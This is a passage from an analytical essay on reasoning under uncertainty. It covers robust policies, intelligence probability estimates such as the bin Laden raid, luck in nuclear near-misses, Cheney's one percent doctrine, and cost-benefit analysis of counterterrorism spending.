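Ord and colleagues' reply about the falling pencil relied on a kind of symmetry. In the second table, the first step of Hansson's procedure would bring up the pandemic that restriction might allow. A self-spreading organism released into the wild would do badly on every part of the fourth step, unlike a new house paint. The procedure gives officials reasons they can state and dispute, but it doesn't settle how much novelty is too much, and two careful people could still disagree about which threats to dismiss.

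### Robust policies and reversible ones

The rules so far take the options as given. Robust decision-making, which researchers at RAND did much to develop, is also a way to find better ones. Analysts run each policy through many models with different assumptions, look for the conditions in which it fails, then revise it and test it again. The aim is a policy that does acceptably in nearly all the models, even if it is the best in few of them. Cremer and Kemp complain that reliance on expected value has pulled the study of existential risk away from best practice in disaster planning and climate science, where this kind of analysis is more familiar.

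Suppose the government in the first table could hold a limited trial and stop it at the first sign of harm. The trial yields 60 if the technology is safe and −50 if it is not. Over the experts' range, its expected value runs from 59.9 down to 46.8. If the government considers anything above 40 acceptable, the trial passes throughout. Permitting fails once the probability of danger exceeds about 5.5%, and restricting never passes. With the trial available, the rules no longer agree:

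| Rule | What the user has to supply | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | A list of possible outcomes, ranked | Restrict |
| Minimax regret | A numerical value for each outcome | Trial |
| Worst expected value over a set | Numerical values and limits on the probability | Trial |
| Gardiner's rule | Judgments about which gains matter little, which results are unacceptable and which threats are realistic | Restrict, if his conditions hold |
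| Steel's proportionality | A safety target and a standard of evidence | Trial, if a loss of 50 meets the target |
| Robust decision-making | A set of models and a standard of acceptable performance | Trial, if the standard is 40 |

The trial does well because the government can reverse it, so an analyst looking for conditions in which it fails would start with reversibility. At a 12% probability of danger, the trial would still beat restriction as long as fewer than about a third of dangerous technologies escaped it and did the full damage of −1,000. A trial of something that copies itself might not meet that standard. Analysts also can't test a policy's robustness against a failure that none of their models include.

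Waiting can be valuable for the same reason. Suppose a two-year study would show for certain whether the technology is safe, and the delay would reduce the benefit of a safe technology from 100 to 90. At a 5% probability of danger, permitting at once is worth 45, while waiting is worth 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 10 = 86. Waiting is worth more because the government can still permit the technology later but could not undo a catastrophe. Permitting at once is better than waiting only if the probability of danger is below about 1%.

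Randall wants precautions to produce evidence as well as protection, which favours trials and monitored releases over outright bans. Some proposals for AI policy rely on the same idea. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 lets American agencies consider deferring a decision while they gather data, but warns that delay also has costs. Sunstein points out that an agency often can't calculate those costs because it lacks the information it is waiting for. In the second table, for example, the pandemic might arrive before the study is finished.

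## Uncertainty in security studies and the case of nuclear war

A government that is unsure about a new technology can sometimes run a small trial and stop at the first sign of harm, but leaders in a confrontation with another state seldom can. Some scholars of international security think their field has served such leaders badly by treating dangers with no known odds as risks that a competent government can calculate and manage.

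### Control power and protean power

Katzenstein and Seybert (2018), in *Uncertainty, Risk, Power and the Limits of International Relations Theory*, connect this mistake with a narrow idea of power. Most other international relations scholars study control power, which the strong exercise through coercion, institutions and their dominant position. It works best where people can foresee who will obey. Protean power is the effect people have by improvising when nobody can foresee much. Migrants have it when they find a way past border guards and gangs on a journey that changes from hour to hour.

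People's behavior depends partly on whether they judge their situation correctly. Those who recognize that it is predictable mostly go along with whoever is in control, while those who recognize that it is uncertain innovate. Officials get into trouble when they keep calculating in an uncertain situation and leave out whatever their models can't include. Katzenstein and Seybert call this "refusal". An example would be a bank that still trusts its risk model after the market has stopped behaving as the model assumes.

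They also say that scholars of security and of the world economy see the world only in terms of risk, which is too strong for at least one founder of nuclear strategy. The economist Thomas Schelling described "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which a government deliberately gives up some control over whether a crisis ends in war. Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, counts 102 uses of "risk" in Schelling's best-known book and only 10 of "uncertainty", but concludes that Schelling understood uncertainty well and many of his readers did not. Word counts are weak evidence here, since most people say "risk" for any danger, whether or not they know the odds. A better question is whether putting a number on a belief makes people forget how little evidence supports it.

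### Hiding uncertainty, waiting and learning by doing

Stein thinks that expressing uncertainty in numbers hides it. Leaders want to feel in control, and uncertainty threatens that feeling, so many of them hide it, often from themselves. An adviser's belief about whether blocking a shipping lane would lead to war comes from experience, memory and familiar stories, and stating the belief as a percentage hides this. Analogies have a similar effect. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, President George H. W. Bush called Saddam Hussein "another Hitler", which made a confusing situation look familiar. The example counts a little against Stein's emphasis on numbers, because the comparison hid a lot of uncertainty without using numbers.

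Other leaders put off deciding. Stein thinks this can be sensible if they do it knowingly and expect the situation to become clearer. But some freeze and do nothing until a catastrophe forces a decision or the problem happens to go away.

She recommends admitting the uncertainty and learning by trial and error, and her main example is American policy after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. President Biden publicly ruled out sending troops to fight unless Russia attacked the United States or its allies, said he would not try to remove Vladimir Putin, and warned of severe consequences if Russia used a nuclear weapon. His administration then armed Ukraine in steps, first with portable missiles and later with rocket launchers, air defences and tanks, pausing to see how Russia reacted. In May 2024 it gave Ukraine limited permission to fire American weapons into Russia. Russia made threats throughout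 but did not attack a NATO country.

### The search for bin Laden

Stein's most striking evidence that numbers hide uncertainty is the 2011 debate over whether Osama bin Laden was in the compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, report that roughly 40 intelligence reviews considered the question. Much of the evidence also fitted other explanations, such as that the compound belonged to another terrorist, a drug dealer or a wealthy recluse.

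President Obama's advisers gave him estimates of 95%, 80%, 40% and 30%, and the senior intelligence official Michael Morell estimated 60%. Kay explains in *The Point Of Probabilities* that they spoke in percentages because the government had required analysts to quantify their confidence after the intelligence failures over Iraq. Obama summed up the discussion as "50-50" and ordered the raid.

Friedman and Zeckhauser take Obama's "50-50" as his estimate of the odds, but Kay thinks he was saying only that he had to decide without knowing. If "50-50" was an estimate, it was a poor summary of what Obama had heard. The plain average of the five figures is 61%, and the average across the people in the room was presumably higher, since most of them said 80%. Friedman said in an interview carried by WUSF (2014) that "50-50" implicitly gave the most weight to the lowest and least credible estimates.

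Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range of probabilities always implies a single figure when someone has to act on it. If one urn holds 40% red marbles and another holds 80%, someone who picks an urn without knowing which is which has a 60% chance of drawing red. Likewise, a president who finds two advisers equally believable, when one puts the chance of an event at 40% and the other at 80%, should act as if it were 60%. The argument is sound once the president has decided how far to believe each adviser. If he has no idea, giving them equal weight is an assumption, and defenders of ranges can object that the single figure hides it.

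The two sides are closer on confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser, like Stein, want analysts to keep confidence separate from probability, and they define it as how much new information might change the estimate.

An example shows why a president needs both. Suppose finding bin Laden is worth 100, raiding the wrong house is worth −60 and doing nothing is worth 0. Raiding is then better than doing nothing at any probability above 37.5%, which includes 50%, 60% and 80%. Choosing between raiding now and watching for another month is harder. At 60%, raiding now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 60 = 36. If a month of watching would show for certain who lived there, waiting would be worth 60, less the expected loss from the chance that bin Laden leaves first. Waiting would be better as long as that chance was under 40%. If the month would teach the agencies nothing, there would be no reason to wait. The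 president can't tell from the 60% figure how much the agencies would learn by waiting.

So the raid is better evidence of advisers reporting their numbers badly than of numbers being misleading, since words would have hidden how much they disagreed. Kay's complaint still has some force. A bare percentage doesn't show whether advisers disagree because they have different sources or because they interpret the same evidence differently, and a president would want to know.

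Agencies have continued to mix probability with confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, say that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define "confidence". The agencies' 2017 report on Russian interference in the American election included a guide to fourteen terms for probability, but its key judgments used "high" and "moderate" confidence instead of any of those terms.

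### What words cost

In *War and Chance*, Friedman (2019) argues that foreign policy officials often avoid assessing uncertainty and make worse decisions as a result. In the chapter *Subjective Probability and International Politics*, he grants that a person could consistently regard all subjective probabilities as meaningless, but he thinks this view has implications that no foreign policy analyst could accept.

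A famous example of the harm comes from 1961, when President Kennedy asked his military chiefs about a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. They privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take "fair" to mean "not too good". Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable and approved the invasion.

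Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured how much such vagueness reduces accuracy. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of the range it would fall into under a vaguer vocabulary. With three levels of confidence, for example, a forecast of 70% becomes 83%. Then they compared Brier scores, where higher means more error.

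| Vocabulary | Bands | Average rise in error, all forecasters | Average rise in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We judge" and similar phrases | 2 | 31.4% | 562% |
| Low, moderate or high confidence | 3 | 11.8% | 236% |
| Seven terms, equal bands | 7 | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Seven official terms of 2015, unequal bands | 7 | 0.7% | 6.1% |

Rounding the forecasts made them less accurate on average, so the precise numbers carried information. The superforecasters' losses look enormous in percentage terms partly because their original errors were so small. For everyone else, rounding to the seven official terms reduced accuracy very little. The study is a strong argument against phrases like "we judge" and "moderate confidence", but a fairly weak one against a careful scale of words.

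The study also provides the least evidence about the probabilities that matter most for catastrophes. In the lowest of the seven equal bands, from 0 to 14%, rounding made the group's typical result slightly more accurate, though it made superforecasters considerably less accurate. Participants made their forecasts on average only 76 days before the questions closed, so the study can't show that anyone can tell a 1% chance per century from a 5% one. Verbal terms would still be worse than numbers, because the official scale defines "remote" as 1% to 5% and has no term for anything lower. An analyst who thought the yearly chance of nuclear war was 0.3% could not use the scale to express that estimate.

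### Overconfident officials

There is now good evidence that officials are overconfident, as Stein fears, though numbers don't seem to be the cause. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials attending four institutions for advanced military education. The officials, who came from more than forty NATO allies and partners, made 63,130 judgments about whether statements on world affairs were true. One such statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

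Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About two-thirds of them would have scored better by answering "50%" to every question. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

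Some officials answered in words instead of numbers, but the problem persisted. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Other officials spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' mistakes before they began, and their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for those who had not. Designing that short lesson required numerical answers to score. These results are the best reply to Stein because they suggest that people already have the habit she fears when they rely on intuition, and that numbers make it visible.

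The survey measured quick intuitions, not finished intelligence reports, and studies of real reports have had more mixed results. One study of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts found underconfidence. Another, of 199 American judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons, found overconfidence that lessened over time.

Friedman advises officials to move their estimates towards the middle, so that an official who thinks something unlikely should consider a figure closer to 40% than to 10%. This suits statements like those in the survey, which were true fairly often, but it would be absurd to apply it to the chance of a nuclear war next year. The study shows that officials know less than they think, but it doesn't show whether their estimates of very rare events are too high or too low.

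### Luck in the nuclear record

No state has used a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945, which Katzenstein says would have astonished the experts of the late 1940s. Many people credit deterrence. Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, emphasizes the role of luck, which political and military leaders have long acknowledged but scholars have not explained. He counts it as luck when an unwanted nuclear explosion was prevented by a failure of the practices meant to control the weapons, or by something unrelated to those practices.

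The definition fits what happened near Moscow in September 1983. Soviet computers mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for five missiles launched by the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had instructions to report any apparent attack to his superiors, who were supposed to retaliate. He decided that it was a false alarm, which he later described as a "50-50" guess at best. Control failed twice that morning, first when the computers raised a false alarm and then when Petrov disregarded his instructions, which made up for the first failure.

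Other incidents are harder to classify. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. Three of the safety mechanisms on one bomb failed, but a low-voltage switch kept it from exploding. An engineer could count this as a success, because the designers had included several safeguards in case some failed. Katzenstein adds that the same switch failed more than twenty times over the next twenty years, which makes the outcome look more like luck. Chatham House (2022) acknowledges much debate about which incidents were close calls.

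Pelopidas also argues that some central facts about nuclear weapons are unknowable. Plausible examples include how a large nuclear war would unfold, which we could learn only by fighting one, and whether deterrence kept the peace during the Cold War, which we can't rerun without the bomb. Pelopidas writes of "catastrophic possibilities" rather than "risk", a word that suggests the odds can be calculated and the danger managed.

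During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American planners preparing to invade Cuba believed that about 10,000 Soviet troops were there. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary at the time, learned at a conference in Havana in 1992 that there had been 40,000, and that the local Soviet commander had for several days controlled short-range nuclear weapons that American intelligence had missed. Any odds the planners gave for a successful invasion would therefore have left out the most important outcome, nuclear war. McNamara then declared that an invasion would have led to nuclear war with 99% probability. Katzenstein dismisses this figure as falsely precise, although McNamara's meaning was clear.

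Pelopidas criticizes nuclear scholarship for a "survivability bias", which he thinks the idea of protean power perpetuates. In Katzenstein and Seybert's account, the people who improvise generally survive the surprise and adapt to it, but a large nuclear war might leave few people able to survive or adapt. Tegmark and Bostrom's similar point about colliders applies less to nuclear war, because many nuclear wars would leave survivors, and someone would probably remember one if such wars were common.

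### Adding up the yearly chance

The political scientist Matthew Rendall is willing to use probabilities that nobody can verify. A yearly chance of nuclear war that sounds tolerable becomes alarming if it persists. If the chance is p each year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That is about 63% if p is 1%, the same as for a flood with a 1% yearly chance, and about 9.5% if p is 0.1%.

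Katzenstein doubts that such odds can be calculated, but he cites a similar estimate from the forecaster Nate Silver, who assumes a 0.35% chance of large-scale nuclear war each year. Katzenstein says that if such a war killed a billion people, this would mean about five million extra deaths a year for the next 200 years, with at least one war expected in that time. But 0.35% of a billion is 3.5 million deaths a year, and the chance of a war within 200 years is about 50%. The five million figure would be right if exactly one war were certain to occur in that time.

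Eighty years without a nuclear war provide only limited evidence about p, the annual probability of one. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would be less than 2% if p were 5%, 45% if it were 1%, and 92% if it were 0.1%. Someone who initially considered 1% and 0.1% equally likely should now assign the higher figure a probability of about one in three. The record makes very high estimates hard to believe, but it leaves open most of the range that Rendall and Silver discuss.

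Rendall's sum also assumes that the danger doesn't fall. If the chance were 1% this year and shrank by a twentieth every year after that, the chance of a nuclear war ever happening would be only about 18%. Katzenstein gives reasons to doubt such a steady decline. Memories of Hiroshima and Cuba are fading, and the United States plans to modernise its whole arsenal. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, adds that institutions and public opinion do little to restrain the leaders of many of the newer nuclear powers, so these leaders' overconfidence and other biases have more influence on what their governments do.

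Pelopidas and Rendall disagree less about the danger than about how to describe it. Anyone who says that the world can't rely on luck forever is making Rendall's argument in words, and must also assume that the yearly chance of nuclear war stays above some fixed level greater than zero. Rendall does not have to know the exact chance, because the argument works for any value that meets this condition.

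Numbers are harder to avoid when a policy reduces one danger but increases another. Suppose that taking missiles off high alert would cut the chance of accidental war from 0.2% to 0.1% a year, but raise the chance of a deliberate attack from 0.1% to 0.15%. The total chance of war would fall from 0.3% to 0.25% a year, or from about 26% to 22% over a century. With slightly different guesses, the same policy would do harm. An official who refuses to guess still has to decide whether the missiles stay on alert, and Pelopidas's vocabulary is little help with that choice.

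### Learning when one error may be final

Stein's account of Ukraine describes about ten steps, from the first portable missiles to the permission to fire into Russia. If each step had carried a 5% chance of provoking a Russian attack on NATO, there would have been a 60% chance that none of the ten provoked one. A policy with a 40% chance of starting that war would therefore probably have looked like a success. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten steps without an attack rule out only a chance above about 26% per step. Even this assumes that the steps were equally dangerous, but the later ones probably tested Russia's restraint more.

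Stein acknowledges this weakness. She points out that leaders may conceal their red lines or not know them until someone crosses them, and that the lines move. She quotes the former Russian diplomat Nikolai Sokov, who warns that a government advancing in small steps will probably not know when it has crossed a red line. Her best defence is that pausing gives a government time to watch for signs of trouble, such as an enemy moving warheads out of storage. This makes small steps safer than large ones if the signs appear before the point of no return, but there is no guarantee that they will.

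Trial and error works better on failures that are not final. Engineers can study a faulty switch, and commanders can study a false alarm, without anyone taking an irreversible step. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base near Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and shot at it. The wrong alarm then rang at a base in Wisconsin, signalling that war had begun. Pilots were already heading down the runway when an officer drove out to stop them. The episode revealed a problem with the alarm wiring and did little harm.

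But organisations must be willing to learn such lessons. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who uncovered many of these incidents in the archives, found that the organisations responsible resisted learning from their mistakes. Petrov received a reprimand, officially for an error in his logbook, and was never promoted again. For almost twenty years the launch code for America's land-based Minuteman missiles was eight zeros, despite a 1962 presidential order to create a more secure system.

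Stein also discusses Dominic Johnson's argument that leaders survive by exaggerating threats, because missing one real danger does far more harm than many false alarms. That rule is reasonable for a country deciding whether to rearm, as Britain was in the 1930s. Petrov's case was different, because if his superiors had acted on the false alarm, they would have started the war they feared. According to Katzenstein, the leaders who lived through October 1962 advised their successors to stay out of any major crisis that might escalate beyond their control.

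## Acting on worst cases in the war on terror

Petrov's decision kept a false alarm from starting a war. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, American leaders were more afraid of missing a real threat than of acting on a false one. Their policies over the next few years show what can happen when a government organises its security around unlikely catastrophes.

### The one percent doctrine

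In November 2001 the CIA told Vice President Dick Cheney that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden in Kandahar a few weeks before the September 11 attacks. The journalist Ron Suskind described Cheney's reaction in a 2006 book and read the passage aloud on PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*. Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...", and that this was "not about our analysis".

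These words are second-hand. In Democracy Now!'s *The One Percent Doctrine*, Suskind said he had more than a hundred sources but would not discuss who they were. The Christian Science Monitor's *Has life in America gotten any safer since 9/11?* recommended Suskind's book but said it had too many re-created conversations.

According to WBUR's *Behind Bush's War On Terror* (2006), Suskind argues that the doctrine guided the policies that led to the Iraq war. The United States invaded in March 2003, mainly on the grounds that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and might give them to terrorists. But Suskind told Democracy Now! that officials had discussed overthrowing Saddam at their first National Security Council meeting in January 2001, ten months before Cheney's remark, and that they wanted to make an example of him. So the doctrine can't explain why they wanted him gone, though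 it plausibly explains why they thought they needed so little evidence to invade.

Washington Monthly points out that the government did not treat every 1% threat as a certainty, and reads the 1% doctrine as an excuse for ignoring unwelcome analysis. That seems right, because officials who accept the rule can assign a 1% chance to almost any danger and then choose which dangers to act on.

### Treating 1% as 100%

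Cheney's rule differs from expected-value reasoning, although both take a small chance of an enormous disaster seriously. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a nuclear attack that would kill 500,000 people. The expected loss is 0.01 × 500,000 = 5,000 deaths. An official who treats the attack as certain counts 500,000 deaths, a hundred times as many.

A war that removed the danger but killed 35,000 people, the toll one group of economists forecast for Iraq, would kill seven people for each one it saved in expectation. An official who treats the attack as certain would calculate that the war saves about fourteen people for each one it kills.

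Cheney's rule, as Suskind reports it, leaves out the harm that acting could cause. If an invasion had a 1% chance of provoking a nuclear attack, an official who applied the rule consistently would have to treat that attack as a certainty too. Even maximin would require the official to compare the worst result of war with the worst result of waiting.

Cheney's rule is the reverse of Nicolausian discounting, since it rounds small probabilities up to one instead of down to zero. Both discard information about how likely a danger is. Under Cheney's rule, a 1% danger gets the same response as a 60% danger. If a government acted on twenty independent 1% dangers, there would be an 82% chance that none of them was real.

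A defender could say that Cheney meant only that a 1% chance of a nuclear attack deserves a drastic response, which expected value can support. Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, give the example of an attack that has a 1% chance of happening each year and would kill 500,000 people, for an expected 5,000 deaths a year. A war that killed 35,000 people would then break even after seven years, if it removed the danger completely and created no new ones. Stern and Wiener would also give extra weight to mass disasters. But this defence relies on multiplying the probability by the harm, which is the analysis Cheney set aside.

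### Limitless damage and unknown odds

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck doubted that anyone could do such sums for terrorism. He argued that industrial societies treated accidents and pollution as side effects of growth, which insurers could estimate and pay for. Modern technology, in his view, had since created a "risk society", whose worst dangers are irreversible and can't be predicted or insured against. His early examples were environmental, and he added terrorism after 2001. He thought governments could only pretend to control such dangers.

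Aradau and van Munster (2007), in *Governing Terrorism through Risk*, object that insurers did not give up on covering terrorism. Insurers declared it uninsurable after the 2001 attacks, and Congress passed a law in 2002 to share their losses, but private companies kept selling cover and shifted some of the risk to investors. The law was supposed to be temporary, but Congress has extended it several times, which supports Beck's argument.

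Aradau and van Munster are more interested in what governments do once they regard a danger as incalculable. Drawing on the French theorist François Ewald, they argue that officials came to see terrorism as a "double infinity": the damage has no limit and nobody can calculate the probability. Officials can't treat such attacks as a regular cost, as Knight's insurer treats fires, so they reason differently:

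1. An attack could do serious and irreversible damage, which no compensation would repair.
2. No level of risk is therefore acceptable.
3. Since nobody knows the odds, officials have to plan for the worst case they can imagine.
4. Waiting for proof could mean waiting for the attack, so the burden of proof moves to the suspects, who must show that they are harmless.

Britain applied the strong form of the precautionary principle to people when it held foreign suspects without trial in Belmarsh prison. Officials, not criminal courts, made these decisions, and the evidence reportedly included a pair of boots donated to Chechen rebels. After the London bombings of July 2005, an official report found that nothing had marked out the four bombers beforehand. Aradau and van Munster argue that if anyone could be a terrorist, profiling particular groups is no longer enough and the state starts watching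 everybody. They see the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq as part of the same effort to forestall an unknowable future. In a 2004 speech they quote, Tony Blair asked critics of the Iraq war whether they would "prefer us to act, even if it turns out to be wrong".

Acting on suspicion can affect many innocent people. Suppose 600 people in a country of 60 million are plotting attacks, and a screening programme flags 99% of them and only one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag 594 plotters and about 60,000 innocent people, so each person flagged would have roughly a 1% chance of being a plotter. Under Cheney's rule, the government would treat everyone flagged as a terrorist.

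Aradau and van Munster describe this logic well but do less to show that it drove policy. Speeches and laws can't show whether precautionary thinking led officials to act or gave them a respectable defence of what they already wanted to do, and Suskind's account of Iraq suggests it was partly a defence. They also conclude that criticism based on evidence is increasingly powerless against leaders who claim the right to decide without evidence. The Belmarsh case is mixed evidence for this. In December 2004 Britain's highest court ruled that the detentions were disproportionate and discriminatory, but most of the judges deferred to the government on whether there was an emergency at all.

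They say little about what a government should do instead. A reviewer in Society and Space similarly complained that their 2011 book on the politics of catastrophe leaves readers to judge the ethics for themselves.

### Possible dangers and probable ones

The sociologist Frank Furedi sees the same habit of mind but thinks it comes from a loss of confidence in knowledge. Furedi (2009), in *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, distinguishes people who think probabilistically, and want to know how likely a harm is, from those who think "possibilistically" and want to know what could go wrong. Since almost anything could, the second group tends to plan for the worst. He adds that governments that do this help terrorists, who then need to do very little to spread fear.

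Furedi finds possibilistic thinking among environmental campaigners as well as hawks. Greenpeace researchers complained that conventional risk assessment treats an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, made the same point in February 2002 when asked for evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction.

The saying is misleading once someone has searched. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that Iraq has hidden weapons, and that inspectors would have a 60% chance of finding them if they were there. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance that the weapons exist falls to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in 2002 and found no such weapons. According to Stern and Wiener, this did not persuade American intelligence agencies.

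Furedi's other main example is weaker. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing software that might misread the new year as 1900, and he regards this as a panic that consultants encouraged. Little went wrong when the date changed, which could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the repairs worked. He doesn't compare places that spent a lot with places that spent little.

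He also criticises imagining worst cases too harshly. Lee Clarke, a sociologist he criticises, values the precautionary principle partly because it makes policymakers think about unintended side effects. Nobody can estimate the probability of a danger they have not thought of, so a list of possibilities is a sensible place to start. In 2002, American officials pictured what might happen if they left Saddam in power much more vividly than what might happen if they removed him.

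### The dangers that pre-emption creates

Stern and Wiener read the US National Security Strategy of September 2002 as the precautionary principle applied to war, since it promised action against threats "before they are fully formed". The American and British governments also shifted the burden of proof to Saddam Hussein, who could hardly have met it. If he had handed over a few weapons, they would have suspected him of hiding more, and when he denied having any, they called the denial stonewalling.

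The economist Olivier Godard disputes the comparison with the precautionary principle, because more careful versions of the principle require proportionality and some attention to costs. Stern and Wiener reply that the strategy was flawed because it matches the cruder versions.

A government that tries harder to avoid missing threats will also act on more false alarms. American analysts had underestimated several countries' weapons programmes, including Iraq's in 1991, and had failed to prevent the 2001 attacks. They later overestimated Iraq's weapons, a judgment that a presidential commission called "dead wrong". American investigators concluded that Iraq had essentially destroyed its stocks soon after the 1991 Gulf War. Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general, said such errors occur because analysts who predict the worst are heroes if they are right and usually escape blame if they are wrong.

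Stern and Wiener list new dangers that the invasion created or could have created:

- It killed civilians, about 24,000 by June 2005 on one count and 100,000 or more by October 2004 on another.
- The occupation angered many Muslims and may have helped al-Qaeda to recruit.
- It tied up troops and attention while Iran and North Korea were much closer than Iraq to deploying weapons of mass destruction.
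- Other states might copy the policy and strike first, or hurry to build nuclear weapons to deter an American attack.
- Weapons material could spread. Thieves took 380 tons of high explosives that international inspectors had sealed and had warned the Americans to guard.

The last of these is especially awkward for supporters of the war, because it would have been worse if they had been right about Saddam. If he had possessed biological weapons and been willing to share them, months of public preparation for an invasion would have given him the time and a motive to do so.

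Proof that the weapons existed would not have been enough to justify invading. It was not strictly necessary either, since a cheap and safe measure can be worth taking against an uncertain threat. But Stern and Wiener put few numbers on the new dangers, and they admit that they could not tell whether the war had raised or lowered the risk of a terrorist attack using weapons of mass destruction.

### How many attacks would justify the spending

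Costs are easier to count for security at home. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) use four quantities: the loss from a successful attack, its likelihood, the share of the risk that a security measure removes, and the measure's cost. Because the likelihood is the hardest to know, they calculate how high it must be for the measure to break even. The number of attacks a year that would succeed without the measure must be at least the measure's cost divided by the product of the loss per attack and the share of risk removed.

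*Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* applies this formula to $75 billion a year of American spending. The last column below gives its results for measures that remove 10% of the risk, and the column before it gives the results of the same formula for measures that work perfectly.

| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks a year to break even, if all risk is removed | Attacks a year to break even, if 10% is removed |
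|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting | $100 million | 750 | 7,500 |
| Boston bombing | $500 million | 150 | 1,500 |
| London bombing of 2005 | $5 billion | 15 | 150 |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 0.375 | 4 |
| Nuclear bomb in a port | $1 trillion | 0.075 | 0.75 |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 0.015 | 0.15 |

*Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), an earlier paper by the pair, is the source of their best-known figure. It estimated that, to be worthwhile, the extra spending since 2001 would have to stop 1,667 attacks a year that each did $100 million of damage, or more than four a day. If each attack did $1 billion of damage, the spending would have to stop 167 a year. The paper put the damage from a successful bomb in Times Square in 2010 somewhere between those two amounts, so the popular version of the figure, 1,667 Times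 Square bombs, assumes the lowest damage in the range and makes the spending look worst.

Counting only deaths gives a similar result. The Cato Institute's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2017) values a life at $15 million. At that value, the $72 billion the government spent on domestic counter-terrorism in 2016 would have had to prevent 4,800 deaths to justify its cost. Terrorists of all kinds killed 172 people on American soil from 2002 to 2017, or about 11 a year, according to the Cato Institute's *Counter Terrorism Spending*.

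The deaths may have been few because the spending worked, and the break-even method allows for this by counting the attacks that would have happened without the spending. But to justify the budget, one would have to believe that without it Americans would have faced a bombing like Boston's every two or three days. Nothing like that happened before 2001, when the government spent much less. Some individual measures do pass the test. According to the Cato Institute (2022), stronger cockpit doors are probably worth their cost, but protecting an ordinary office building would be worthwhile only if attacks on it were a thousand times more likely.

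The nuclear rows are less reassuring. If the $75 billion eliminated the risk of a nuclear bomb at Grand Central, a yearly chance of 1.5%, close to Cheney's 1%, would justify all of it. Anyone who calls the budget wasteful must therefore think either that nuclear terrorism is much less likely than that or that most of the money does little to prevent it. The second claim is easier to defend, because there is no record from which to estimate the chance of an attack, whereas guards outside office buildings clearly can't stop a nuclear bomb in a harbour.

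### Too much calculation or too little

These critics agree that governments overreacted but disagree about the cause. Beck, Aradau and van Munster blame the attempt to control a danger that nobody can measure. Aradau and van Munster argue that the methods used to do this always fail eventually, and that each failure becomes a reason to collect more data and watch more people. Furedi, Stern and Wiener, and Mueller and Stewart blame officials for not calculating, or for stopping calculating when the answer was inconvenient.

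Cheney's words support the second group, as does the White House's treatment of the war's costs. It was reluctant to give an estimate, and its economic adviser Lawrence Lindsey apparently lost his job for saying publicly that the war would cost between $100 billion and $200 billion. Stern and Wiener found no sign of a regular process for reviewing such decisions, although the White House already reviewed the costs and benefits of environmental rules.

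But the people who did calculate were often wrong. Before the invasion, Davis and colleagues, the economists who forecast 35,000 deaths, compared the war with continuing to contain Iraq. They expected the war to cost $125 billion over about thirty years and to bring large net benefits. In less than three years it had cost about $268 billion and killed about 32,000 people, according to a later study by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec that Stern and Wiener report. An official who wanted the war could have cited the prewar analysis in good faith.

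William Nordhaus did better by giving a range. He estimated that the war would cost about $100 billion over a decade if it was short, and $1.9 trillion if it dragged on, with a long occupation, continuing resistance and expensive oil. A president could not have used this range to predict which war he would get, but it was a fair warning, and what followed resembled the second scenario.

The intelligence failure also gives some support to those who distrust calculation. Officials claimed to know more than they did, rather than admitting that they knew little and acting anyway. The British government's dossier on Iraq left out warnings about how thin the evidence was.

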